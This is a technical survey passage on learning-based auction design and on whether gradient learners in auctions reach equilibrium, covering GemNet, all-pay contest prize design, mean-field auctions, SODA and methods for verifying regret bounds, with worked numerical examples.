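A network can guarantee strategyproofness if it offers each bidder a menu. *Differentiable Economics* illustrates this with RochetNet, a design for a single buyer. Suppose she values item A at $2, item B at $3 and the pair at $5. The menu offers A for $2.50, B for $1, both for $4, or nothing for free. The program picks the option that is best for her according to her bid. If she bids truthfully, she gets B and gains $2. Lying can't get her a better option, because her bid doesn't affect the menu.

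*GemNet* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2024) extends this to several bidders. Each bidder's menu can depend on the others' bids but not on her own. Menus like this can describe every strategyproof auction, so the approach doesn't rule out the best one. The difficulty is that two bidders may choose the same item.

Suppose a menu offers one item to each bidder for 90% of the other's bid. If the values are 0.60 and 0.58, the prices are 0.522 and 0.54, and both bidders want to buy. This happens in a tenth of all auctions when values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Drawing lots to choose the winner would break strategyproofness, because the first bidder could gain by reporting 0.70. Her rival's price would rise to 0.63, which is more than he would pay, while her own price stayed at 0.522.

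GemNet first trains its menus to maximise revenue, with a penalty for selling the same item twice. It then checks a grid of possible bidder values for points where the bidders' choices conflict. At those points, it solves an optimisation problem to raise prices just enough that each bidder prefers an option that is still available. A solution always exists because bidders can always take nothing and pay nothing.

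Real values usually fall between grid points, so the repair leaves a safety margin. There is a limit on how fast the learned menus can change with the bids, so the payoff from any option can differ only by a limited amount from its payoff at the nearest grid point. If each payoff changes by at most half the margin, the best option stays the best. The same reasoning gave the 2ε bound for payoff tables.

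The margin in the proof is too small when bidders want more than two items. If grid points are ε apart, each item's value can be ε/2 higher than at the nearest point, so three items together can be worth 1.5ε more. The printed margin allows only ε for this, plus a separate allowance for changes in the menu. A larger margin would fix the problem but lower revenue somewhat, while a finer grid would fix it but take more computing time.

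Without shortcuts, the repair would take about three years of computing time for two bidders and two items, because it requires solving 10,000 optimisation problems that take 9,771 seconds each. Wang and colleagues skip grid points with no conflict and remove options that no bidder would choose, among other savings. This leaves 3,527 problems that take about a second each. But the number of grid points still grows exponentially with the number of bidders and items.

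Affine maximisers are an older way to guarantee strategyproofness. They choose the allocation a with the highest score

Σ wᵢvᵢ(a) + β(a)

where wᵢ is a weight for each bidder and β(a) is a bonus for each allocation. Each winner pays according to how much her presence lowers the rest of the score. With one item and equal weights, a bonus of 0.5 for not selling acts as a minimum price of 0.5, which gives Myerson's optimal auction. A network such as AMenuNet (2023) can learn the weights and bonuses, and the result is strategyproof whatever it learns. But with several items, the best auction may not have this form.

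Wang and colleagues compared average revenue when bidders want every item and each value is between 0 and 1. The last column gives the better result of RegretNet and a later version called RegretFormer:

| Auction | Each item sold separately | AMenuNet | GemNet | RegretNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.833 | 0.863 | 0.878 | 0.908 |
| 2 bidders, 5 items | 2.083 | 2.277 | 2.310 | 2.437 |
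| 3 bidders, 3 items | 1.592 | 1.632 | 1.675 | 1.681 |
| 3 bidders, 5 items | 2.657 | 2.801 | 3.124 | 2.651 |

In the first three rows, GemNet earns 1% to 3% more than AMenuNet and up to 5% less than RegretNet. For two bidders and two items, Wang and colleagues also report GemNet's revenue as 0.8979 in their text, so the gap to RegretNet may be smaller. The original RegretNet paper reported 0.878 for the same auction.

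The last row is less reliable. RegretNet did worse there than selling the items separately, which suggests that training went badly. GemNet's revenue per item is also surprisingly high, at 0.62 compared with 0.56 in the three-item auction.

GemNet also recovered the one known optimum for several bidders and several items, a special case in which each value can take only two levels. A seller who needs a guarantee that bidders can't gain by lying would choose GemNet or an affine maximiser, while one who can tolerate a little dishonesty may earn more with RegretNet. GemNet covers only bidders who add up the values of their items or want just one item. RegretNet can handle bidders with a separate value for every package, but according to *Differentiable Economics*, current methods can do this only for two items.

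### Predicting the result of a contest

Honest reporting doesn't help in contests, because the participants have nothing to report. Everyone puts in effort, and only the best entries win prizes. Netflix, for example, once offered a million dollars for improvements to its recommendation system, and the losing teams got nothing for their work. Economists model such contests as all-pay auctions, in which every bidder pays her bid whether she wins or not.

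Gemp, Anthony and colleagues (2022), in *Designing all-pay auctions using deep learning and multi-agent simulation*, look for the best way to divide a fixed prize budget of 1 among the top places. Their method has three stages:

1. Draw many prize schemes at random. For each one, simulate players who learn to compete, and record how useful the best entry is to the organiser.
2. Train a network to predict that usefulness from the prizes alone.
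3. Start from one scheme and improve it by following the slope of the network's prediction.

The simulated players use fictitious play, choosing among 1,001 bid levels for 100,000 rounds. In the last stage, the program multiplies each share of the budget by an amount that depends on its slope, then rescales the shares to add up to 1. It applies this update to the differences between successive prizes, so a lower place never pays more than a higher one.

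The network predicts the organiser's payoff without anyone having to estimate a payoff table for the players. But the prediction depends on how the players learn. Gemp and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, the reinforcement learning algorithm described earlier. It produced the same bids as fictitious play when the first prize was at least 0.8, but different bids when the prizes were more equal. Gemp and colleagues suggest that a cautious organiser could consider only the schemes on which both methods agree.

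With three bidders, we can check the simulations against the exact equilibrium. Let y be the probability that a given rival bids less than b. A bidder wins the first prize, w₁, if both rivals bid less, and the second prize, w₂, if exactly one does. Players earn nothing on average in equilibrium, so the bid equals the expected prize:

b = w₁y² + 2w₂y(1 − y)

If the winner takes everything, b = y² and the best bid averages 0.6. The three bids add up to 1 on average, so 0.4 is wasted on losing entries. The same calculation gives the waste for other schemes:

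| First prize | Second prize | Waste in simulation | Exact waste |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.491 | 0.490 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.460 | 0.460 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.430 | 0.430 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.399 | 0.400 |

A second prize increases waste but makes a very poor result less likely. Gemp and colleagues assume that an entry with effort below about 0.1 is useless, and that further effort has diminishing returns. If the winner takes everything, the highest effort among three entrants falls below 0.1 about 3.2% of the time. With prizes of 0.8 and 0.2, this happens 0.9% of the time, but the average highest effort drops from 0.60 to 0.54.

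For three bidders, the method chose a scheme almost identical to the true optimum. For four, it chose prizes of 0.77 and 0.23, and a player could gain only 0.0003 by deviating from the simulated strategy.

The test is harder with ten bidders. Without noise, the method gave the whole budget to the winner. The exact equilibrium suggests that giving a fifth of it to the runner-up would raise the organiser's score by about half a percent of its maximum. The method therefore lost very little, but an organiser deciding whether to offer a second prize would have got the wrong answer.

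The method is most useful when luck affects the quality of an entry, because nobody knows the equilibrium for the kinds of noise that Gemp and colleagues studied. More equal prizes protect players who work hard but are unlucky. With ten bidders and a random error of up to 0.01 in either direction, the best scheme split the budget evenly between the top two. With errors of up to 0.06, the best scheme gave 44%, 32% and 15% of the budget to the top three and the rest to fourth place.

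However, the last of these results rests on strategies that are not close to equilibrium, since a player could gain up to 0.09 by deviating. Gemp and colleagues consider this relatively low because the random errors cover a range of 0.12. But with a budget of 1 and ten players, the prizes average only 0.1 per player, so a gain of 0.09 is large. The trend towards more prizes may hold, but the exact amounts are uncertain.

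### Following the slope through an equilibrium

Gemp and colleagues have to simulate many prize schemes for each new kind of contest. A designer who knew how the equilibrium responds to small changes in the payoffs could improve the rules directly. Equilibrium solver networks can supply this information, as Marris and colleagues suggested.

In the correlated equilibrium closest to uniform, the two drivers at the crossing crash about 15% of the time. If the designer fines drivers for going, the formula behind the Neural Equilibrium Solver (NES) gives a crash rate of 13% for a fine of 0.1 and 6.5% for a fine of 0.5. She can use the slope of the crash rate to adjust the fine, without searching through every possible fine.

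Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, train a network to do this for many games at once. The network takes a description of a problem and outputs changes to the players' payoffs. A solver network, trained beforehand in the same way as NES, predicts the equilibrium of the new game. The program then scores how good this equilibrium is for the designer and passes the gradient of that score back through the solver to update only the first network's weights.

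The method uses correlated equilibria because a designer can also act as the mediator who sends the signals. A tolerance of 0.01 keeps the chosen equilibrium from jumping when payoffs change slightly. Nash equilibria are less suitable because they can appear or disappear as the rules change.

Thoma and colleagues tested the method on two-player games with three kinds of problem. In contract design, an employer sees only the result of two workers' efforts and promises payments based on it. In machine scheduling, players choose which machine will run their jobs, and the designer uses taxes to make the last machine finish sooner. In the third problem, the network produces a game whose equilibrium should match a given target. The scheduling games had 2 to 12 actions per player, and the others had 2 to 16.

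They judged each result twice, first with the solver network and then with an exact solver. The last column shows how much an ordinary local search could improve the network's answer:

| Task | Equilibrium | Solver network | Exact solver | Exact solver, after local search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: increase in employer's payoff | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
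| Scheduling: reduction in finishing time | Correlated | 0.339 | 0.096 | 0.352 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.211 | 0.050 | 0.077 |
| Matching a target: remaining distance | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 | 0.133 |
| | Coarse correlated | 0.043 | 0.071 | 0.028 |

The results are much worse when the exact solver computes the equilibria. In the contract task with correlated equilibria, four fifths of the improvement disappears, and the contracts leave the employer worse off in 48% of the games. Training rewards the first network for any game whose predicted equilibrium is good for the designer, even if the prediction is wrong. Thoma and colleagues suggest retraining the network that predicts equilibria on the new games as they appear.

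The matching task went better. A game with a uniform equilibrium would be 0.400 from the target on average, and even the exact figures are clearly lower than that.

### Auctions with crowds of bidders

A payoff table is impractical for an auction with hundreds of bidders and several rounds. In *Scalable Neural Incentive Design with Parameterized Mean-Field Approximation*, Corecco, Thoma and colleagues (2025) instead model the auction as a mean-field game, in which each player responds to the distribution of everyone's behaviour and is too small to change it alone.

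This makes the chance of winning easy to calculate. Suppose there are enough goods for 30% of the bidders. If 20% bid more than 0.6 and another 25% bid exactly 0.6, someone who bids 0.6 wins with probability (0.30 − 0.20)/0.25 = 0.4. The calculation is the same for a thousand bidders as for a million.

Corecco and colleagues prove a bound on the error from this simplification that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of bidders, so 100 times as many bidders makes the bound ten times smaller. The bound covers both the seller's revenue and what a bidder could gain by deviating. Earlier proofs required payoffs to change smoothly, which they do not in an auction.

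Adjoint mean-field incentive design (AMID) learns the rules for a series of auction rounds. A network with about 200,000 weights receives the round number, the distribution of bids and the amount left to sell. It outputs how much to sell in this round and what the winners pay. For each version of the rules, the program starts with a simple bidding strategy and updates it 400 times, each time making the more profitable bids more likely. It then works backwards through these updates to find how a change in the rules would have changed the final bids and the revenue.

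Working backwards normally requires storing every update. AMID saves only some of them, about one in 20 for 400 updates, and recalculates the others as needed. For an auction with 25 rounds, this reduced memory use from about 17 gigabytes to 0.8, with almost no change in running time. With 50 rounds, the ordinary method needed more memory than one graphics processor had, while AMID used 1.1 gigabytes.

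The main tests had four or five rounds and 100 possible values. In some versions, bidders' values changed between rounds or winners could return to buy more. The learned rules raised more revenue than a first-price auction in all three tests, and AMID also did better than methods that adjust the rules without using gradients. With about 100 bidders, revenue in simulated auctions was already close to the mean-field prediction.

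A plain first-price auction is a fairly weak baseline, since adding a minimum price alone can raise revenue. The method also needs exact formulas for how values change between rounds, so it could not work with a black-box simulator.

### Combining auction design with learned bidding

Parkes asked in 2021 whether networks that design auctions could be usefully combined with networks that learn to bid in them. He hoped this would extend automated design to auctions with several rounds and to auctions that resist collusion.

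Thoma and colleagues come closest to the combination he described, with one network that changes the rules and another that predicts how players will respond. But their games are small payoff tables without private information, so none of them is an auction. AMID designs auctions with private values and several rounds, but it computes bidding strategies by repeated updates instead of with a network. It also needs many interchangeable bidders, so it would not suit the spectrum sale Parkes described, which has only three bidders.

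Other researchers have used reinforcement learning for both sides of the problem. Thoma and colleagues mention the AI Economist (2022), in which simulated workers adapt to tax policies, but note that the workers are not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. *Differentiable Economics* cites several studies of multi-stage auctions but lists their design as an open challenge.

Regret measures only what one bidder can gain by acting alone, so low regret doesn't rule out collusion. In a second-price auction with values of 0.9 and 0.6, neither bidder can gain by lying. But if the second bidder agrees to bid zero, the price falls from 0.6 to zero, and the two can share the savings. This auction still meets the standard of strategyproofness used by RegretNet and GemNet. To design auctions that resist collusion, training would also have to include a search for agreements between bidders, which the objectives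 described here don't.

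## Whether training settles on an equilibrium

In self-play, every player keeps adjusting her strategy in whatever direction currently raises her payoff. If only one player were learning, her payoff would rise until no small change could improve it. When several players learn at once, each player's improvement changes the problem for the others, and their strategies may never settle.

### Learners that spiral away from equilibrium

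Suppose two players each choose a number. The first chooses x and wants the product xy to be as large as possible, while the second chooses y and wants it to be as small as possible. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of the first player's payoff is y and the slope of the second's is −x, so with a step size of 0.1 both players update as follows:

x ← x + 0.1y  and  y ← y − 0.1x

From (1, 0) they move to (1, −0.1) and then to (0.99, −0.2). The squared distance from equilibrium changes from x² + y² to

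(x + 0.1y)² + (y − 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²)

Every step therefore multiplies the distance by √1.01, or about 1.005, so play spirals outwards and the distance doubles about every 140 steps. Smaller steps slow the spiral but never reverse it.

Heidekrüger and colleagues acknowledged this problem when they introduced NPGA. *On the Convergence of Learning Algorithms in Bayesian Auction Games* (Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues, 2024) reviews worse cases. In games defined by ordinary payoff tables, gradient learners can diverge or behave chaotically, and for some games every learning dynamic has starting points from which it never reaches a Nash equilibrium.

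### What no-regret learning guarantees

No-regret algorithms provide a general guarantee about average play. Over many rounds, a player using one earns an average payoff almost as high as if she had played the single best action throughout. Gradient ascent with suitable step sizes is a no-regret algorithm when the set of strategies is bounded. If every player uses such an algorithm, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria.

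The players' current strategies may still go round in circles, and even the average can be far from a Nash equilibrium. Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction both value the item at 1, and both know this. In the Nash equilibrium they both bid 1, so the seller earns 1. Now suppose a mediator always recommends the same bid to both of them, and a coin toss decides who wins. The mediator draws the bid at random, and it is at most b with probability

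1/(e(1 − b)), for b between 0 and 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

A bidder who follows the recommendations earns 1/e on average, or about 0.37. If she commits to a fixed bid b, she wins whenever the recommendation is lower and keeps 1 − b, which also averages 1/e. No fixed bid does better, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the seller earns only 0.26. A bidder who was told to bid 0.30 would gain by bidding 0.31, but the definition excludes deviations that depend on the recommendation.

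### NPGA's convergence proposition

Bichler and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for NPGA in symmetric auctions where all bidders share one network. If expected payoffs change smoothly with the bids and the step sizes are suitable, NPGA almost surely converges to an approximate local equilibrium.

The proof relies on a potential function, a single function that rises by exactly as much as a player gains whenever she alone changes her strategy. If a game has one, all the learners are increasing the same function, so they cannot cycle. Bichler and colleagues argue that in a symmetric auction, the payoff each bidder earns when all bidders use the same strategy is a potential function. The perturbations and the network's limited size add an error, which shrinks as the perturbations get smaller and the network can represent bid functions more accurately.

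Even as stated, the proposition guarantees less than a full equilibrium. The equilibrium is only local, so a bidder might still gain from a large change of strategy. It is also ex ante, so bids can be poor at values that rarely occur. And the proposition covers only equilibria in which all bidders use the same strategy. In a second-price auction, for example, there is also an equilibrium in which one bidder bids the highest possible value and everyone else bids zero, which a shared network cannot represent.

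A more serious problem is that learning increases the bidders' shared payoff in the proof, but NPGA can decrease it. In the two-bidder first-price auction, the shared payoff when both bid θv is (1 − θ)/3, which is highest when both bid zero, as a cartel would. When NPGA moves from θ = 0.4 towards the equilibrium at 0.5, this payoff falls from 0.200 to 0.167. NPGA moves in this direction because it perturbs only one bidder's network at a time, so it follows what that bidder gains by changing alone, which the shared payoff doesn't measure.

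In a footnote, the 2024 paper by Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues confirms that bidders' payoffs do not rise along the learning path, even in the symmetric case. The proposition therefore doesn't explain why NPGA works in first-price auctions. This doesn't affect the experimental evidence. In the original experiments, NPGA reached the same equilibrium from different starting networks.

With only one weight, convergence is easy to see without a potential function, because the slope of a bidder's own payoff always points towards θ = 1/2. But a network with 141 parameters can change in many more ways during training, and it can cycle instead of converging.

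### Slopes that point away from the equilibrium

Another way to prove convergence is to study the slopes directly. Let F(s) be the list of all players' slopes when they use the strategies s. At an equilibrium s\*, no player can gain by moving a little towards any other strategy, so

F(s\*) · (s − s\*) ≤ 0 for every s

The dot means that we multiply each slope by the matching change in strategy and add up the results. Mathematicians call this a variational inequality, and two further conditions make such problems easier to solve:

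- **Monotonicity:** (F(s) − F(t)) · (s − t) ≤ 0 for every pair s and t. With a single player, this means that her payoff has diminishing returns.
- **The Minty condition:** F(s) · (s − s\*) ≤ 0 for every s. Wherever the players are, their slopes never point away from the equilibrium overall.

If either condition holds, some algorithms provably find the equilibrium, though plain gradient ascent may not. The game with payoff xy only just satisfies both. Its slopes are (y, −x), and their dot product with (x, y) is zero, so each step is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium at (0, 0). Plain gradient ascent therefore spirals outwards, but methods that use the slopes from one step ahead can converge.

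For auctions, the situation is almost the reverse. Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues prove that monotonicity fails in both first-price and second-price auctions, even with two bidders and evenly spread values. Two weaker versions of monotonicity also fail. The second-price auction satisfies the Minty condition, so at least one algorithm, which needs rather a lot of computation, is certain to find the truthful-bidding equilibrium. The first-price auction violates this condition, even arbitrarily close to the equilibrium.

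An example from a later paper shows what goes wrong. Both bidders start by bidding 0.8v for values up to 0.5, and 0.4 + 0.2(v − 0.5) for higher values. A bidder with value 0.75 bids 0.45, which is more than the equilibrium bid of 0.375. But half of all rivals bid between 0.4 and 0.5, so raising her bid by 0.01 would beat another 5% of them. Each extra win is worth 0.30, so on average she gains 0.015 from the extra wins and loses only 0.0075 to the higher price. Following her slope therefore raises her bid further. Bidders with low values move toward equilibrium, but the average squared distance from it still rises at first.

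Learning can move away from the equilibrium temporarily and still succeed, just as regret in PSRO can rise before it falls. When Bichler, Lunowa and colleagues tried bid functions made of two straight pieces, gradient learning reached the equilibrium from every starting point, even when it moved away for a while.

They also prove that the first-price auction has only one solution among bid functions that rise everywhere at or above some minimum rate. A gradient learner that settles on such a function has therefore found the equilibrium. The proof doesn't rule out learners that cycle forever, and it doesn't cover flat bid functions, such as the all-zero bids on which NPGA can get stuck.

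### A proof that the largest error shrinks

In November 2026, Bichler, Hierhager and Höhener proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Payoff-Gradient Learning in Möbius Pricing Games* that gradient learning converges in symmetric first-price auctions. The current strategy itself converges, not just its average over time. The proof tracks the largest error at any value instead of the average squared error.

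For two bidders with evenly spread values, let α(v) be the current bid and let y(v) = α(v) − v/2 be its error. In continuous time, the error at each value changes at the rate

−(v/α′) × y′ − y/α′

where α′ and y′ are the slopes of the bid function and of the error as v increases. The first term moves errors from lower values to higher ones, and the second shrinks them. In the example above, the bidder with value 0.75 has an error of 0.075. The first term adds 1.125 because larger errors are arriving from lower values, and the second subtracts only 0.375, so her error grows at a rate of 0.75.

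But at the value where the error is largest, the error curve is normally flat, so y′ is zero. That leaves only the shrinking term, so the largest error must fall. Much of the proof deals with bid functions that have kinks or flat stretches, where these slopes don't exist.

The speed depends heavily on the number of bidders. If t is the number of steps times the step size, and values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the largest error is at most

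e^(−t) for two bidders, and (1 + (n − 2)t)^(−1/(n − 2)) for n ≥ 3

The bound falls to 0.1 at t ≈ 2.3 with two bidders, t = 9 with three and t ≈ 12.5 million with ten. Bids at low values improve most slowly, as they did for NPGA, because they almost never win. Play can therefore be close to equilibrium in payoffs long before every bid is accurate.

The theorem even covers bidders who all start by bidding zero. Payoffs have no usable slope at that starting point, so the proof defines learning from flat strategies as the limit of a step-by-step algorithm. Under this definition, the bids begin to separate immediately.

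The result also covers some auctions of several identical units and some forms of price competition, but not risk-averse bidders or all-pay contests. It assumes the learner can adjust the bid at each value separately, but changing one weight in a neural network shifts many bids at once. It also requires all bidders to share one strategy and make the same updates. If they learn independently, random noise alone can make their strategies differ, and whether they still converge is an open question.

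### SODA: probabilities instead of a network

Simultaneous online dual averaging (SODA) avoids the difficulties of neural networks by not using one. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner (2023), in *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games*, divide values and bids into steps and store a probability for every combination. Each round has three parts:

1. For each value, calculate what every possible bid would earn on average against the rivals' current strategies.
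2. Multiply these payoffs by a step size and add them to a running score for each bid.
3. Make the probability of each bid proportional to e raised to the power of its score.

Suppose a bidder with value 0.8 can bid 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5, and her rival bids half his own value. The three bids earn 0.30, 0.32 and 0.30 on average. If all scores start at zero and the step size is 10, the probability of bidding 0.4 rises from 33% to 38% after one round. That probability would reach 79% after ten rounds if the rival's strategy stayed the same. In practice the rival is learning too, so the payoffs change every round.

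This design helps because a player's expected payoff is linear in her own probabilities. Suppose SODA settles on one bid for each value. If another bid on the grid earned more against the settled strategies, its score would gain on the chosen bid's score in every round and eventually overtake it. The settled strategies must therefore be an equilibrium of the game with discrete values and bids. Unlike NPGA's proposition, this argument rules out large profitable deviations as well as small ones. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner also prove that in single-item auctions, such an equilibrium approximates an equilibrium of the original auction, if one exists.

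In experiments, SODA came close to the known equilibria of single-item auctions, combinatorial auctions and contests. It solved symmetric auctions in seconds and was much faster than NPGA in other auctions with few bidders and items. It also doesn't need NPGA's computationally intensive search for profitable deviations once it has converged. Two other standard learning algorithms gave similar results on the same grid, which suggests that SODA's success depends more on the structure of auctions than on its update rule.

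But the guarantee applies only if SODA settles, and nobody has proved that it always does. The discretised auctions do not satisfy monotonicity or a related condition called variational stability.

### Auctions with only one possible average

SODA is a no-regret algorithm, so its average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria even if its current strategies keep changing. If an auction has only one coarse correlated equilibrium, the average must approach the Nash equilibrium. Mete Ahunbay and Martin Bichler studied when auctions have only one in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2024).

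*Simultaneous Gradient Learning in First-Price Auctions* (Bürgermeister, Bichler and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. In symmetric first-price auctions, the equilibrium is unique if the cumulative distribution of values is strictly concave, meaning that low values are more common than high ones. It is also unique in all-pay auctions, which the 2026 convergence theorem does not cover. For evenly spread values, numerical tests suggest that the coarse correlated equilibria approach the Nash equilibrium as the grid becomes finer. When high values are more common, the set of coarse correlated equilibria can stay large however fine the grid is, so the general no-regret guarantee puts little constraint on prices.

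Gradient ascent has no regret against some further deviations, including certain small changes that depend on the bid the player was going to make. Bürgermeister and colleagues therefore define a smaller set, the Bayesian semicoarse correlated equilibria, and prove that the average play of gradient ascent approaches it. They then search this set for the outcome furthest from the Nash equilibrium.

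In one test, the probability that a value was below v was v², so high values were more common. With a grid of ξ steps, the average squared distance between the worst outcome's bids and the equilibrium bids was roughly 1/(10ξ). For 20 steps, the typical distance is about 0.07, not much more than one grid step. The set of outcomes shrank more slowly when high values were much more common than low ones.

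This is good evidence that gradient ascent avoids the worst coarse correlated equilibria, but it does not prove that the set shrinks to a single point. Bürgermeister and colleagues stopped at about 30 steps because the calculations became too slow and numerically unstable. Their theorem also assumes exact gradients and applies to plain gradient ascent rather than SODA's usual update rule.

*Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (Ahunbay, Zheng and Lin, 2026) gives a full proof for auctions where the bidders' values are fixed and public. It assumes that values and bids are whole numbers and that the two bidders with the highest values use gradient ascent. The other bidders may do anything except bid above their values. The seller's average revenue is then eventually at least the second-highest value minus 2. If both leading bidders value the item at 100 cents, the seller eventually earns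 at least 98 cents on average, compared with about 26 cents in the coarse correlated equilibrium described earlier.

### A small auction in which learning cycles

Other learning rules can fail to reach equilibrium even in small auctions. *On the Role of Tie-Breaking Rules in the Convergence of Fictitious Play* (Heymann, 2026) studies fictitious play between two bidders with two possible values and three possible bids above zero. When tied bidders have an equal chance of winning, play settles into a permanent cycle far from the symmetric equilibrium. The cycle is stable, so nearby strategies are drawn into it.

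Whether fictitious play converges depends on how the auction breaks ties. When bidders can choose from only a few amounts, ties are frequent, and a bidder who wants to avoid one has to raise her bid by a whole step. When bids can be any amount and bidders with higher values bid more, ties almost never happen, so the tie-breaking rule makes little difference.

Heymann's example shows that when an analyst replaces continuous bids with a coarse grid, a tie-breaking rule that hardly mattered before can determine whether the learners ever settle. This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem for first-price auctions, which concerns gradient learning with continuous bids. Nor does it mean that fictitious play usually fails, since fictitious play came very close to equilibrium in the auctions that Heymann and Mertikopoulos tested.

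## Checking that a learned strategy is close to equilibrium

Without a payoff model or a known formula, the main evidence that learned strategies are close to equilibrium is an estimate of their regret. An analyst can use the simulator to measure what each player currently earns, but can test only some of the possible deviations. When both bidders in the two-bidder auction bid two thirds of their values, each has a regret of 1/72 (about 0.0139). An analyst who tests only a switch to 0.6v finds a gain of 0.0089, and one who tests only higher bids finds no gain. The largest gain found is only a lower bound on regret, so failing to find a profitable deviation doesn't prove that regret is small.

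In *Computing Bayes-Nash Equilibria in Combinatorial Auctions with Verification*, Bosshard, Bünz and colleagues (2018) give an extreme example of a mistake they call false precision. If the analyst allows only bids of zero, any algorithm will immediately report an equilibrium with no regret, because bidders have no other bid to switch to.

With too few simulations, noise can instead push the estimated regret well above the true regret. An analyst who compares a thousand deviations and picks the one with the highest simulated payoff will often pick one that did well by chance.

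### NPGA's grid search

For auctions without a known equilibrium formula, Bichler and colleagues estimate the regret of NPGA's strategies by simulation. They draw 4,096 (2¹²) values for a bidder. At each value, they test 1,024 (2¹⁰) evenly spaced bids and average each bid's payoff over another 4,096 draws of the rivals' values. They then subtract the payoff of the network's bid from that of the best bid at each value and average the differences. One estimate uses about 17 billion (2³⁴) simulated auctions.

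If a bidder makes a single bid between 0 and 1, a grid of 1,024 points places neighbouring bids about 0.001 apart. If she makes four bids, the same number of combinations allows fewer than six levels for each bid.

The results can also be noisy when bidders earn very little. In the three-bidder auction for an item of unknown common value, the learned strategy had no measurable loss against equilibrium opponents, but the loss estimated by grid search was 2.5%. With ten bidders, the estimate averaged 6.8% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points.

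If values are correlated, the program must also draw the rivals' values conditional on the bidder's own value. An ordinary simulator draws everyone's values together, so Bichler and colleagues had to derive these conditional distributions separately. Their estimate approaches the true regret as the grid becomes finer and the samples larger, but they give no bound on the error for a particular grid and sample size.

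### What a low average can hide

The grid search measures ex ante regret, which averages over the bidder's values, so large losses at rare values can have little effect on it. Suppose a bidder in the two-bidder auction follows the equilibrium strategy but bids zero when her value is above 0.99. She gives up a payoff of about 0.5 at those values, but her average loss is only 0.005, or 3% of her equilibrium payoff.

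A random sample may miss even rarer mistakes entirely. If a bidder plays badly at one value in 10,000, a sample of 4,096 values will include none of the bad ones about two thirds of the time. Bichler and colleagues note that a strategy with exactly zero ex ante regret is also optimal at almost every individual value, but this is not guaranteed when regret is even slightly above zero.

Low regret also doesn't mean that the learned bids are close to the equilibrium bids. Against a rival who bids half his value, bidding Δ too much or too little reduces a bidder's expected payoff by 2Δ², as long as the bid stays between 0 and 1/2. An error of 0.05 therefore reduces it by only 0.005. With ten bidders, a bidder with value 0.3 should bid 0.27, but bidding zero would reduce her expected payoff by less than a millionth.

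NPGA's networks never learned to bid on the last unit in the four-unit VCG auction. The estimated loss was small, but the learned bids typically differed from the equilibrium bids by 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1. Analysts who want to predict bids rather than payoffs therefore need a stricter test than low regret.

### An upper bound for every value

Bosshard and colleagues showed how to bound regret at every possible value by checking only some of them. Their method assumes that bidders' values are independent, so a bidder's chance of winning with a given bid doesn't depend on her own value. Her expected payoff from that bid therefore rises in a straight line as her value increases. Her best expected payoff at each value is the highest of these lines, which together form a curve that bends upwards. Between any two values, this curve never goes above the straight line joining its endpoints.

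Suppose the rival bids half his value, and the strategy under test bids 0.2 for all values from 0.4 to 0.5. A bid of 0.2 wins 40% of the time, so a bidder with value v earns 0.4(v − 0.2) on average. At v = 0.4 this is 0.08, which is also the best possible payoff. At v = 0.5 it is 0.12, while the best possible payoff is 0.125. Regret is at most 0.005 at the endpoints, so it can't exceed 0.005 anywhere in between. In this example, making the interval ten times narrower makes the bound a hundred times smaller.

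The proof requires strategies that are constant on each interval, so the program first turns the bid function into a series of small steps. An analyst could do the same with a trained network, but the guarantee would cover the stepped copy, not the network.

The method works for any allocation and payment rules, but it requires independent values and payoffs that are linear in a bidder's value, which excludes risk aversion. It therefore could not have confirmed NPGA's results on how risk aversion and correlation affect core-selecting auctions. For such cases, Bosshard and colleagues use the largest regret they find on a dense grid of values, which isn't an upper bound on regret.

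They tested the method on eight versions of the three-bidder spectrum sale with independent values. With 2¹³ values, the upper bound matched the largest regret on the grid to within the computer's rounding error, so very little was lost between grid points. The match can't rule out errors in the regret at each point, because both figures rely on the same local search for the best bid and the same kind of random sampling. Pieroth and Sandholm (2024), in *Verifying Approximate Equilibrium in Auctions*, criticise the bound for leaving out the errors from the search and the sampling. The sampling error is probably small here, since repeating the check with new random numbers changed the result by less than a millionth. The search error would be harder to notice if the search always missed the same profitable bid.

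The computation needed for verification rises quickly with the number of packages each bidder wants. In the auction with four local and two global bidders, each bidder wants two packages. Under first-price rules, Bosshard and colleagues checked a grid of 100 × 100 values and bounded regret at 0.0019 for every bidder. Verification took 115 of the 198 core-hours. Under the nearest-VCG rule, they reached the same bound with a grid of 35 × 35 values, but verification took 2,961 of the 3,921 core-hours because the payments are harder to compute. Both totals are far below the 54,384 core-hours that Heidekrüger and colleagues quoted for this auction. With four packages per bidder, however, a grid with 100 levels for each package would contain 100 million points.

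### Including every source of error

Pieroth and Sandholm derive a bound that also covers sampling error and the limits of a grid search. Computing the bound requires only samples of the bidders' values and bids.

The main difficulty is that a grid of test bids can miss a profitable bid when many rivals bid the same amount. Suppose a rival bids half his value but never more than 0.4, so he bids exactly 0.4 a fifth of the time. A bidder with value 1 who also bids 0.4 earns 0.54 on average if a coin toss settles ties. If the analyst tests only multiples of 0.1, she finds nothing better, because 0.3 earns 0.42 and 0.5 earns 0.50. But a bid just above 0.4 earns almost 0.60.

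To rule this out, Pieroth and Sandholm assume that no small range of values is too likely and that bids rise with value, neither too slowly nor too fast. Rival bids are then spread out enough that only a few can fall between neighbouring grid points. The assumption excludes strategies with flat stretches, which are common when an auction has a minimum price or bidders have limited budgets. It also excludes an NPGA network that bids zero over a range of values.

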